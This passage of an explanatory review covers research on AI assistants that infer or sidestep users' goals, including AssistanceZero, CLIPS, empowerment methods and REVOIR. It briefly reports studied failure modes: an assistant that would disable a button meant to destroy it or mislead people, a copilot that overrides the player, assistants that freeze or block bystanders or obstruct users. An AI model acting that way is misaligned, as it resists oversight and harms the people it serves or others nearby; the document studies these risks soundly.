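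The person was also simulated, so the 30-point penalty reflects the researchers' view of how people would react. The researchers excluded from the test any case where the person could finish the whole task alone, which is where holding back matters most.

### When the robot cannot keep asking

A warehouse robot could often learn a worker's goal by asking, but it cannot keep interrupting someone who is concentrating. In *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026) study a helper that has to infer the goal by watching. In their simulation, a worker has to collect keys and open doors to reach one of several rooms. In one example, the worker heads towards a blue key, and the probability the helper assigns to one of two goals rises from 0.5 to about 0.8. The helper fetches the key and opens the blue door, which shortens the worker's route from 17 steps to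 11.

The helper updates its estimate of the worker's goal after each of the worker's actions. It then chooses the job that would save the most steps on average across the possible goals, and can change this choice later. Shen and colleagues compared it with simpler helpers on about 500 tasks. Working alone, the worker took an average of 40 steps per task.

| Helper's method | Steps saved, two goals | Steps saved, five goals | Steps saved, all tasks |
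|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the nearest key to the nearest door | 1.9 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Treats all goals as equally likely throughout | 13.3 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| Commits to a goal after six actions | 11.4 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Commits once a goal passes a threshold | 14.5 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| Keeps updating its belief | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.7 |

The helper that never tried to infer the goal still achieved about three-quarters of the best method's savings, because it chose jobs that were useful for several goals. Inference helped even less when the worker behaved erratically. When half of the worker's actions were random, tasks took 76 steps with the helper that updated its estimate of the goal and 78 with the one that treated all goals as equally likely.

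The results also suggest that committing to a goal early is risky when there are many possible goals. But the threshold for committing was very low in this comparison, 0.05 above an equal share. With five goals, the helper committed at a probability of 0.25 and could not change its choice later, so a higher threshold might have worked better.

The simulation counts only the worker's steps, so a useless job by the robot counts as harmless unless it makes the worker's route longer. The simulated worker also finds a new best route as soon as a door opens. A real worker might not notice the open door, or might stop to find out why the robot had taken the key.

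## A Minecraft assistant that helps build a house it has not been shown

The warehouse helper chose among at most five goals and the folder assistant among 226. A house made of blocks has far too many possible designs for an assistant to list. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build a house it had not been shown in Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with cubes. They modelled the task as an assistance game, in which the user and the assistant share one reward.

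### One reward, known to one player

An assistance game has these parts:

| Part | Symbol | In the building task |
|---|---|---|
| States | s | The blocks in place and where both players stand |
| Person's actions | aᴴ | Move, place a block, break a block or do nothing |
| Assistant's actions | aᴿ | The same |
| Reward parameters | θ | The design of the house, which only the person sees |
| Shared reward | R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | Points that both players receive at each step |
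| Transition probabilities | T | How the two actions change the state |
| Starting probabilities | P₀ | How likely each design and starting state is |
| Discount factor | γ | How much less a point is worth if it comes a step later |

At each step, both players see the state, choose an action and receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Both try to maximize the discounted total reward.

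*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced this model. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers what people value from their behavior. If a robot watched someone who wants coffee in the morning and adopted her values, it would want coffee itself. In the cooperative version, the robot tries to get her the coffee.

The ordinary method also assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, which rules out teaching. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to a woman and a paperclip 0.49. She makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she made one of each, she would get only 1.00, but a robot that recognized she was teaching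 it would make 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 to gain 4.1. The same holds whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

The hidden-goal model behind the folder assistant can't account for such hints because it treats the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model her as a second decision-maker who has a reason to teach the assistant.

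### Why a fixed user model makes the game a POMDP

A full solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that work best together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding this pair amounts to solving a POMDP in which an imaginary coordinator instructs both players. They concede that nobody can program a person to follow her half. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) adds that in an efficient solution, the person might just send the robot her reward parameters, and both could then use ordinary reinforcement learning. The model therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for people to communicate their goals.

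Laidlaw and colleagues instead fix the person's policy in advance and use it as the assistant's user model. The assistant can then treat her actions as part of how the world changes, with known probabilities. Only the design is hidden, so the assistant faces a POMDP. The simulated builder still reacts to the blocks around her, but she does not change how she builds to suit what the assistant believes.

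### The building task

The players, who cannot talk, build on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. Each space holds one of ten block types, including air. The designs come from a collection of houses that people built in Minecraft, and Laidlaw and colleagues set some of these aside for testing. They estimate that there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

The reward depends on how many blocks the players would still have to place or break to finish the house. An action that reduces this number by one earns a point, and an action that increases it by one loses a point. With a gain and a loss of one point each, the formula from LookOut gives an action threshold of 0.5 if the assistant considers only the immediate reward.

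Ignoring the discount, the points over a whole game add up to the progress made towards the finished house. If the assistant misplaces a block and the builder breaks it, the pair loses a point and then regains it, so the only lasting loss is time. The reward doesn't account for the builder's annoyance or the attention she spends watching the assistant.

### How PPO learned to build almost nothing

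Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO trains an assistant over many games, making an action more likely if the rewards that followed were better than expected. The assistant easily learned to build houses when it could see the design, but it built 0% of the house on average when it could not. The simulated builder placed or broke 203 blocks with the assistant that could not see the design and 200 with no assistant.

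The rewards were too noisy to learn from. They included points for the builder's actions, which the assistant controlled only indirectly. Even a sensible guess about the next block sometimes lost a point, and a game could last 1,500 steps. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks tended to lose points, because an untrained assistant is usually wrong. PPO learned to avoid both actions before it learned to predict the design.

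To reduce the noise, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself. A shared reward gives the same point for a correct block whoever places it, but with a separate reward, the assistant loses a chance to earn a point each time the person places one. The assistant would also benefit from the person's mistakes, since it could earn reward by fixing them.

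The results show no sign that the assistant obstructed the builder, and the pair completed slightly more of the house than before the change. But even with further training to encourage correct blocks, the best PPO assistant built only 7% of the house and saved the builder about nine actions.

### Separating prediction from action

AssistanceZero, the method that worked, learns to predict the design separately from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and can tell who has won. An assistant that cannot see the design knows neither what the builder will do next nor how many points an action will earn, so its neural network has to predict both. The network takes in the history of the game and has four outputs:

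| Output | What it gives | Use in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A probability for each action the assistant could take | Picks out actions worth trying |
| Value | The expected reward from now on | Scores the point where a simulation stops |
| Goal | The probability of each block type in each space | Estimates the points an action would earn |
| Person's action | The probability of each action she might take next | Simulates her response |

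Before acting, the assistant runs many short simulations. In each one, it picks an action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, samples a likely response by the builder, and works out the new state. It estimates the points for an action by averaging over the possible designs. If a space has a 0.7 probability of being stone, 0.2 of being wood and 0.1 of being empty, placing stone there earns 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4 points on average, while placing wood loses 0.6. Each simulation ends when it reaches a situation that earlier simulations have not reached. The network estimates the value of that situation, and the search uses this to update the scores of the actions that led there. After all the simulations, the assistant favours the actions it tried most often.

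In training, the network learns to match the search results, the rewards that followed, the builder's actual next action and the true design, which is available because the software chose it. Its predictions about the design therefore improve even in games where the assistant does nothing, the behavior PPO got stuck in.

With the same simulated builder that PPO had failed to help, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and used only the policy output. A version without memory built nothing useful, since the blocks in place do not show who placed them or in what order.

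### Eight models of a builder

An assistant that works well with a simulated builder may fail with a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight user models, using 18 recorded games played by five people. In half of the games, an experienced player helped without seeing the design.

Two of the models were trained only to earn points. Three were trained to imitate the recorded players, one on the games without a helper, one on the games with a helper, and one on all 18. The other three added a tree search to the imitation models, which favours actions that are both typical of people and productive. In the table, a lower prediction error means the model gave higher probabilities to what people did.

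| User model | Prediction error, people alone | Prediction error, people with a helper | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Imitation, games alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
| Imitation, games with a helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| Imitation and search, games alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% |
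| Imitation and search, games with a helper | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% |
| Imitation and search, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% |

The reward-only models built much faster than people and predicted them badly. The imitation models predicted people best but built too slowly, probably because small errors led them into situations that the recordings did not cover. Adding search to the imitation models brought their speed close to people's but made their predictions slightly less accurate. The speeds were close partly because Laidlaw and colleagues chose a search setting that produced this result.

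They then trained an assistant with each user model and tested each assistant with all eight models. Assistants trained with imitation and search did best overall, and those trained with the reward-only models did worst. The folder assistant worked well enough with a model that assumed users were nearly rational, but its users had only a few clicks to make. In a long building job, people differ from an efficient builder in many more ways, so an assistant that assumes they are efficient will misinterpret their actions.

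### Results with simulated and real builders

For the main comparison, the simulated builder used imitation and search based on all 18 games. Working alone, it needed about 245 actions to place and break blocks. With AssistanceZero's assistant, it needed 179, and the assistant built 26% of the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant by imitation, much as developers train language models before using human feedback. A network first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's next action, then learned to copy the human helper in the recordings. This assistant only reduced the number of actions the builder took to 241.

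Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each practised on one house, then built it four more times in varying order: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human player who could not see the design. They did not know which helper they had. On a five-point helpfulness scale, AssistanceZero's assistant scored 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero's assistant than alone.

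This is good evidence that an assistant can learn from a simulated builder and still help real people, even though the simulation was based on only five players. It is weaker evidence about disruption, because counting blocks mostly doesn't measure it.

The study also lacks a full comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF because raters can approve of a response that only looks helpful, whereas an assistance game scores the assistant on the true goal. They say RLHF is hard to apply here because raters would have to compare single actions. More than half of the assistant's actions are movements, so raters might have to decide whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. They add that imitation alone often comes close to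 RLHF in language models. But their imitation-trained assistant had only nine games with a human helper to copy, so its low score is weak evidence of how well RLHF would do with plenty of data.

### What a removed block tells the assistant

Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one game, it built the walls too high. The builder broke one block, and the assistant broke the others at that height.

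Nobody programmed this response. It follows from the user model and from what the network has learned about houses. Suppose the assistant gives a 0.7 probability that the top row of a wall belongs there. If it does, the builder would break one of its blocks with probability 0.01, by accident. If it does not, she would break one with probability 0.2. After she breaks a block, the probability that the row belongs is:

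(0.7 × 0.01) / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.007 / 0.067 ≈ 0.10

If the blocks in the row should either all stay or all go, breaking each remaining one now earns 0.8 points on average (0.9 − 0.1). One action by the builder saves her many more, and she doesn't have to stop and answer a question. This works because blocks are easy to replace. She couldn't undo the deletion of the only copy of a password file.

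### Adding words to actions

Builders in this game cannot give the assistant instructions such as "lower the walls". *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, an assistant that uses both what people do and what they say. In one example, someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and CLIPS infers that she needs three of each.

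CLIPS assumes that a person plans for both herself and the assistant, carries out her own part, and sometimes mentions a few steps of the plan aloud. For each possible goal, it calculates how likely her movements would be under such a plan, and a language model estimates how likely she would be to describe the planned steps in the words she used. CLIPS multiplies these two probabilities by the goal's prior probability to update its belief, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the possible goals.

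Like the robot arm that learned only from joystick commands, CLIPS ignores its own past actions when inferring the user's goal. Otherwise, if it had stood still so far, it would treat this as part of her plan and conclude that she didn't need help with her goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a player needs keys to reach one of four gems. The table gives the average probability assigned to the right gem, including by 100 people who saw some of the same puzzles.

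| Method | Probability of the true goal |
|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 |
| People | 0.67 |
| Words only | 0.55 |
| Actions only | 0.31 |
| GPT-4V, an early model that could read images | 0.29 |

CLIPS could also go beyond the literal request. When a player asked for one red key but needed two, it fetched both. When a player asked it to unlock "the red door" and there were two red doors, it chose the one that led to two of the gems.

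But CLIPS checks every possible goal, which works for four gems but would not be feasible for 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. AssistanceZero can handle many more goals because its network predicts what belongs in each space instead of listing whole houses. CLIPS also cannot ask questions, and the player it helped was simulated.

### When a person builds in order to be understood

People can also use their actions as hints, as the woman with the staples did. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows that a robot that ignores this possibility can become impossible to correct.

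In the paper's example, two blocks are already stacked. A person adds one block, and then a robot adds the last. The person wants either an L, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, or a wider shape, which needs both at the side. Suppose she wants the wider shape, to which the robot gives a probability of 0.25, and she puts her block at the side.

A literal robot assumes that she chooses as if she were building alone. Someone who wants the wider shape would always start at the side, and someone who wants the L would do so half the time. If b is the robot's initial probability for the wider shape, its new probability is:

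b / (b + (1 − b) × 0.5) = 2b / (1 + b)

When b is 0.25, this is 0.4, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes an L. If she had started on top, the robot would have put its block at the side and still completed an L. She cannot get the shape she wants whenever b is below one-third.

A pragmatic robot assumes that the person considers how it will react. Someone who wanted the L would place the first block on top, because that rules out the wider shape. If the first block goes at the side instead, the robot infers that the person wants the wider shape. If the person is fully rational, the robot becomes certain after one action, whatever it believed before.

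Lazarski and Fisac prove that this short calculation gives the best possible teamwork if every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. The proof does not cover the staples example, where the person loses 0.02 by sending the signal. It also does not cover the Minecraft task, because a builder with tens of thousands of possible actions cannot pick out one of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses by placing a single block.

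The usual objection to pragmatic robots is that they depend more heavily on their user model. If someone who wants an L happens to start at the side without meaning anything by it, the pragmatic robot confidently builds the wrong shape, while the literal robot would have built the right one. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot still gives the person more control over the outcome, because it responds more to what she does. This is an advantage for someone who has learned how the robot interprets her actions, but a newcomer may not know that she is sending a signal, and in this example she has no second chance to correct it. Lazarski and Fisac checked their method by calculation, without human participants.

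### Goals that change or that people do not yet know

In the standard game, θ stays the same from start to finish. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, allow the goal to change between rounds. In each round, the person sees the current goal and acts, the assistant responds to her action, and both receive a reward. They have no shared code at first and have to learn one through practice. The measure of success is assistance regret:

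regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give both players learning methods that achieve α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63. If the best pair of policies would earn 0.8 points a round, the players are sure to approach an average of at least 0.51. No efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction in general, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

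Over T rounds, the total regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing a new policy, the total grows roughly as √T, and halving the average takes only four times as many rounds. The methods work because the person rarely changes how she signals, and the assistant adapts quickly when she does.

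These guarantees require the person to follow a particular learning method, which real people would not do. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, but someone arranging photos or building a house does not give it scores. Each round is a single exchange, so the results do not cover a long job in which the goal changes halfway.

A builder may also not know what she wants until she sees it. Chan and colleagues found that some people who learn badly alone are easy to help. Suppose someone keeps an option after a good result and switches after a bad one. Alone, she never settles, because she leaves even the best option after one bad result. But the assistant can tell from her next choice whether the last result was good. If the assistant decides which option to try each time, the two together can do as well as an ideal learner who sees every result.

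*Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ml research paper* still argues that an assistant should model a person's learning, but raises the concern that the paper's setting may be too simple to be interesting. AssistanceZero has a richer task, but its builder sees the finished design from the start. If a real builder tried a high wall, disliked it and broke a block, the assistant would treat this as evidence about a design she had in mind all along.

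## Assistants that widen a person's options without guessing the goal

AssistanceZero needed a simulated builder and a large collection of houses before it could work out what a person was building. Some researchers think an assistant can often help without working out the goal, by giving the person more options. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot that clears a path helps her wherever she is going, and she still does the walking herself.

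### Counting options in bits

The measure behind this idea is empowerment, the information a person's actions carry about later states. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005. If a person in state s takes a series of actions A and ends up in state S, it is:

empowerment(s) = the largest possible value of H(S) − H(S | A), over all the ways she might choose A

H is entropy, as in the folder assistant's guarantee. H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about where she will end up, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows her actions.

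Suppose a woman can reach two rooms. If she chooses each half the time, an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about where she will end up, and seeing which way she walks removes all of it. Her empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If a robot opens a door to a corridor with six more rooms, she can reach eight, and her empowerment rises to log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The robot can do this without an estimate of which room she wants. A second door into one of the eight rooms would add nothing, because she could already reach that room. A lift that stopped at a random floor whichever button she pressed would also add nothing, because her actions would not affect where she got out.

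### AvE

Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment to whatever else the assistant's reward contains, such as a penalty for collisions:

reward = ordinary reward + c × the person's empowerment

They first tested this on a grid where blocks hemmed in a simulated person. A robot could move the blocks but could not see which square she wanted to reach. The table gives the results of 100 trials with the person in the centre and a block on each side of her.

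| Robot's method | Person reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

The robots that inferred the goal failed by putting a block on the square the person wanted to reach. The person then stopped and waited next to the block, which gave the robots no more movement to learn from. Du and colleagues conclude that inferring the goal works better than empowerment when the list of possible goals is short and correct, and that a robot stuck in this way could switch to empowerment.

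They also tested people on Lunar Lander, the game that Reddy and colleagues used to study shared control. Exact empowerment took too long to compute, so the software simulated ten random flights from each position and measured how widely their end points spread. Twenty people landed 33% of the time with a copilot trained with this measure as a reward bonus, and 17% of the time with one trained without it. The bonus led the copilot to slow and steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. Both copilots also earned reward for landing at the right site, although they could not see where it was, so the experiment did not test empowerment alone.

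### Counting only the options people use

The original formula gives credit for rooms the woman never visits. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replace it with effective empowerment, which depends on how she actually behaves. If she can reach eight rooms but only ever goes to two of them, equally often, her empowerment is 3 bits and her effective empowerment is 1 bit. Over a whole task, it is:

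effective empowerment = expected sum over all steps t of γᵗ × I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is her action at step t, s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time, I is the information the action carries about that state, and γ is the discount factor, as in an assistance game. Oddly, someone who always does the same thing in a given situation scores zero on this measure there, even if she gets exactly what she wants.

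To estimate this, neural networks learn to predict later states with and without the person's latest action as input. Suppose the predicted probability that a pot of soup will be ready is 0.8 given that she has just added an onion, and 0.4 without information about her action. If she adds the onion and the soup gets made, the assistant's reward is log₂(0.8 / 0.4), or 1 bit.

Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a simulated cook in place of a real person. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points with the new assistant, 39 with an assistant that inferred rewards, and 5 with AvE. But the pair scored 69 with an assistant that acted at random, which is better than with the inference method, so the comparison is weak evidence of what good inference could achieve.

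Myers and colleagues also prove that raising effective empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum for the person's average reward, provided that the assistant looks far enough ahead and the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over every state of the world. Real preferences aren't spread that evenly, since most people care whether a room is clean but hardly anyone cares where each speck of dust is.

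### A coding assistant that stops at a real choice

Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts out right but later relies on a wrong assumption. The programmer accepts it and then has to repair the rest. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train an assistant to write the predictable part and stop. Typing predictable code gives a programmer almost no influence over the program, so an assistant that types it for her brings her sooner to a decision that matters.

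The method, called Empower, cuts a finished program at a random point and has a language model estimate how probable the following text is. It then selects the longest continuation for which:

−log₂(probability of the continuation) < η

With the threshold η at 0.32, a continuation's combined probability has to stay above 0.8. Suppose the code so far ends with "for i in range(" and the program continues with "len", "(nums)" and "):", to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99. Their combined probability is 0.94. The first instruction inside the loop has a probability of 0.3, which would lower the combined probability to 0.28, so the continuation ends at the colon. From many such examples, the assistant learns to finish the line and leave the body of the loop to the programmer.

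Nobody has to rate suggestions, and another AI model, Gemma 3, wrote all 4,138 training programs. The model that estimates the probabilities is not given the problem each program solves, so a line that makes sense only to someone who knows the task counts as a choice.

Predictability is an imperfect test of what matters because it only sets an upper limit on influence. The assistant may stop before a variable name that is hard to guess but makes no difference to what the program does. The method still involves guessing what the programmer wants. A language model's prediction of the next line depends on what the program seems to be for, and the assistant has written instructions to infer what the person wants next. But the assistant never lists possible goals or assigns them probabilities.

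Ellis and colleagues first had AI models take the programmer's role on 554 competition problems. The table shows the share of problems solved with Empower and with the best of the other methods. Those methods included the untrained model and versions trained to write suggestions of a fixed length.

| Assistant | Gemma 3 as programmer: Empower | Gemma 3 as programmer: best other | Llama 3.3 as programmer: Empower | Llama 3.3 as programmer: best other |
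|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The gain is large in most cases, but the two-point difference for Qwen3 8B with Llama 3.3 is too small to mean much. As the programmer, Llama 3.3 accepted a larger share of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens (word fragments) per suggestion than from Empower. It still solved fewer problems with the untrained assistant, so a high acceptance rate does not show that an assistant is useful.

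Eighteen people worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was Empower and the other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The participants did not know which was which. Fourteen of them (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
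| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

By these figures, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and passed over about 191, compared with 21 accepted and 312 passed over from the other assistant. Empower's advantage therefore came largely from making fewer unwanted suggestions, though people still passed over more than nine in ten of those it made. By the formula for LookOut's action threshold, suggestions with an 8% chance of acceptance are worth showing only if the harm of an unwanted one is less than about one-eleventh of the benefit of a wanted one.

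It is unclear how much of the preference comes from stopping at the right places, because the study did not test an assistant that made equally few and equally short suggestions but stopped at arbitrary points. After a pilot, Ellis and colleagues also raised the threshold to 4, which lets a continuation's probability fall to about 6%. A continuation can reach that level even when each token is likely, since 26 tokens in a row with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of about 6%. The participants had also just spent 25 minutes on the problem, so they probably knew what they wanted to write.

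A preference formed in 15 minutes may not reliably predict the effects of longer use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, warns that training for short-term satisfaction may favour behaviour that disempowers users in the long run.

### When more options do not help

When empowerment was weighted too heavily, Du and colleagues' copilot overrode the player and hovered, so the craft never landed. It could still go almost anywhere from mid-air, and landing would have ended those options. Reaching many goals means giving up options in this way. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and then have fewer choices of holiday, and they do not want assistants to obstruct such decisions. In the photo folder, an empowering assistant might make renaming easy to undo, but it would have little reason to rename the other 37 files.

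A person's influence can also be worthless to them. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that an assistant can maximise empowerment while putting every goal out of reach. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps. The assistant can either open the way to the goals or block them and turn on a board of seven switches unrelated to any goal.

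With the board on, she can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each of three steps. That makes 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals open, she can reach one of four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none. That makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits, so the assistant turns the board on.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that this problem affects both AvE and the method of Myers and colleagues. It is clearer for AvE, because the measure Myers and colleagues use, effective empowerment, depends on what the person does. Someone who ignores the switches would score zero with the board on and 2 bits with the goals open. The problem returns if she flips switches at random.

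Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose counting goals instead of states. For every goal a person might have, they take the probability C that she would attain it if she tried, with a deduction for delay. In its simplest form, their measure is:

power = log₂(sum over all possible goals of C²)

Someone who is sure to reach any of four goals has 2 bits. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, and she has 0 bits. On the switchboard every C is zero, so the assistant would make the goals reachable.

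This measure also allows for human error, so more options are not always better. If a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one, the best menu has 19 options. If she is only seven times as likely, the best menu has six. The measure also gives the assistant a reason to check instructions before doing something irreversible. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time. Asking her to confirm once raises C from 0.89 to 0.96, but asking a second time would lower it slightly.

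The repair brings back two things empowerment was meant to avoid, a list of possible goals and a user model for each, although the assistant does not estimate which goal the person has. Heitzig and Potham also expect side effects, though they are not sure these are undesirable. Their assistant would usually allow people to pause it but would disable a button that would destroy it, because people would then lose its help permanently. It might also mislead people about one another if knowing the truth would reduce what they could achieve. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), includes a grid-world experiment and a call for tests with real people.

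Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground, in which the assistant starts with no idea of the person's goal and gives some goals more weight as it watches her. That would make it much more like assistants that infer goals, except that it would still value her ability to change her mind.

### Help at someone else's expense

An assistant that gives its user more options may leave other people with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in small grid worlds with a user, an assistant and a bystander. They count the bystander as disempowered if her effective empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. The table shows how often the bystander was disempowered in 400 random layouts, 100 for each type of assistant.

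| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Sometimes the assistant harmed the bystander by doing nothing. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant didn't move the box because the user never needed to go to that corner. In another, an assistant that could not pull boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal.

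These results are at least as bad for goal inference as for empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as a nuisance and freezes her to stop them. The empowerment calculation already treats her movements as random, so the assistant gains less by freezing her. The 27% figure may also look better than it should because it comes from a comparison with a random assistant, which will sometimes freeze her too.

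One remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, found no such loss in a resource-sharing task, where an agent trained to increase several others' choices did as well as one trained directly to prevent their failed attempts to get a resource.

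A plain sum still allows a large gain for one person to outweigh a loss for another. Heitzig and Potham instead combine people's power in a way that protects whoever has least:

combined power = −log₂(sum over all people of 2^(−ξ × power))

A larger ξ gives more protection. With ξ at 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined power of 1. If the assistant raises the user to 4 bits and reduces the bystander to 1, the plain sum rises from 4 to 5, but the combined power falls to 0.83, so the assistant should not make the change. To apply either rule, the assistant would have to know what each bystander can do, including strangers passing through the room.

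## REVOIR and the choice between asking and acting

An assistant that is unsure what a user wants can ask. The folder assistant and the robot arms never asked, partly because people reveal their goals as they click or steer. Someone who types a request and waits for the result gives no further clues, so a question may be the assistant's only chance to learn more before it acts.

But a clarifying question also interrupts the user, who has to reply before the work can continue. LookOut used a utility for asking that someone had chosen in advance. An assistant can calculate part of that utility by working out what it would do with each possible answer.

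### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better the assistant expects to do with the information than without it. In the photo folder example, there is a 0.6 probability that the woman wants all forty files renamed. Without asking, the assistant's best choice is to rename them, which is worth 3.6 on average. If it knew what she wanted, it would rename the files only if she wanted that, gaining 10 with a probability of 0.6, or 6 on average. Her answer is therefore worth the difference, 2.4. If the time and attention the question takes are worth 2 to her, asking is still 0.4 better than renaming at once.

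When she is concentrating, unwanted renaming does 30 units of harm. An assistant that could not ask would then stay silent, so the value of the answer rises from 2.4 to 6. But the question now does her 2 units of harm if she wants the help and 16 if she does not, an average of 7.6, so the assistant should not ask.

Many systems instead choose the question that most reduces their uncertainty, measured in bits of entropy. Suppose the photos are equally likely to be for an album, a slideshow, a website or a backup. She would want the same names in each case, and the purpose gives no clue to whether she wants every file renamed. Asking what the photos are for removes 2 bits of uncertainty, while asking whether to rename them all removes only 0.97. An assistant that maximises information gain will therefore interrupt her to ask about the purpose, even though the answer has zero value because it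 could not change what the assistant does.

### How REVOIR decides

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to assistants built on language models. It treats the conversation as an assistance game with a fixed user model. Its method, REVOIR, needs no training because a language model does each step when a request arrives.

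Suppose someone asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. She might mean the 1947 film, with Edmund Gwenn, or the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough. The language model first lists five things she could mean, each in a sentence. It then rates from 0 to 10 how well each one fits the conversation, and REVOIR rescales the ratings to add up to one. The resulting weights are the assistant's belief about what she means. This belief is rougher than one computed with Bayes' rule, but that would require a list of every possible intent and a reliable prior for each, which nobody could supply.

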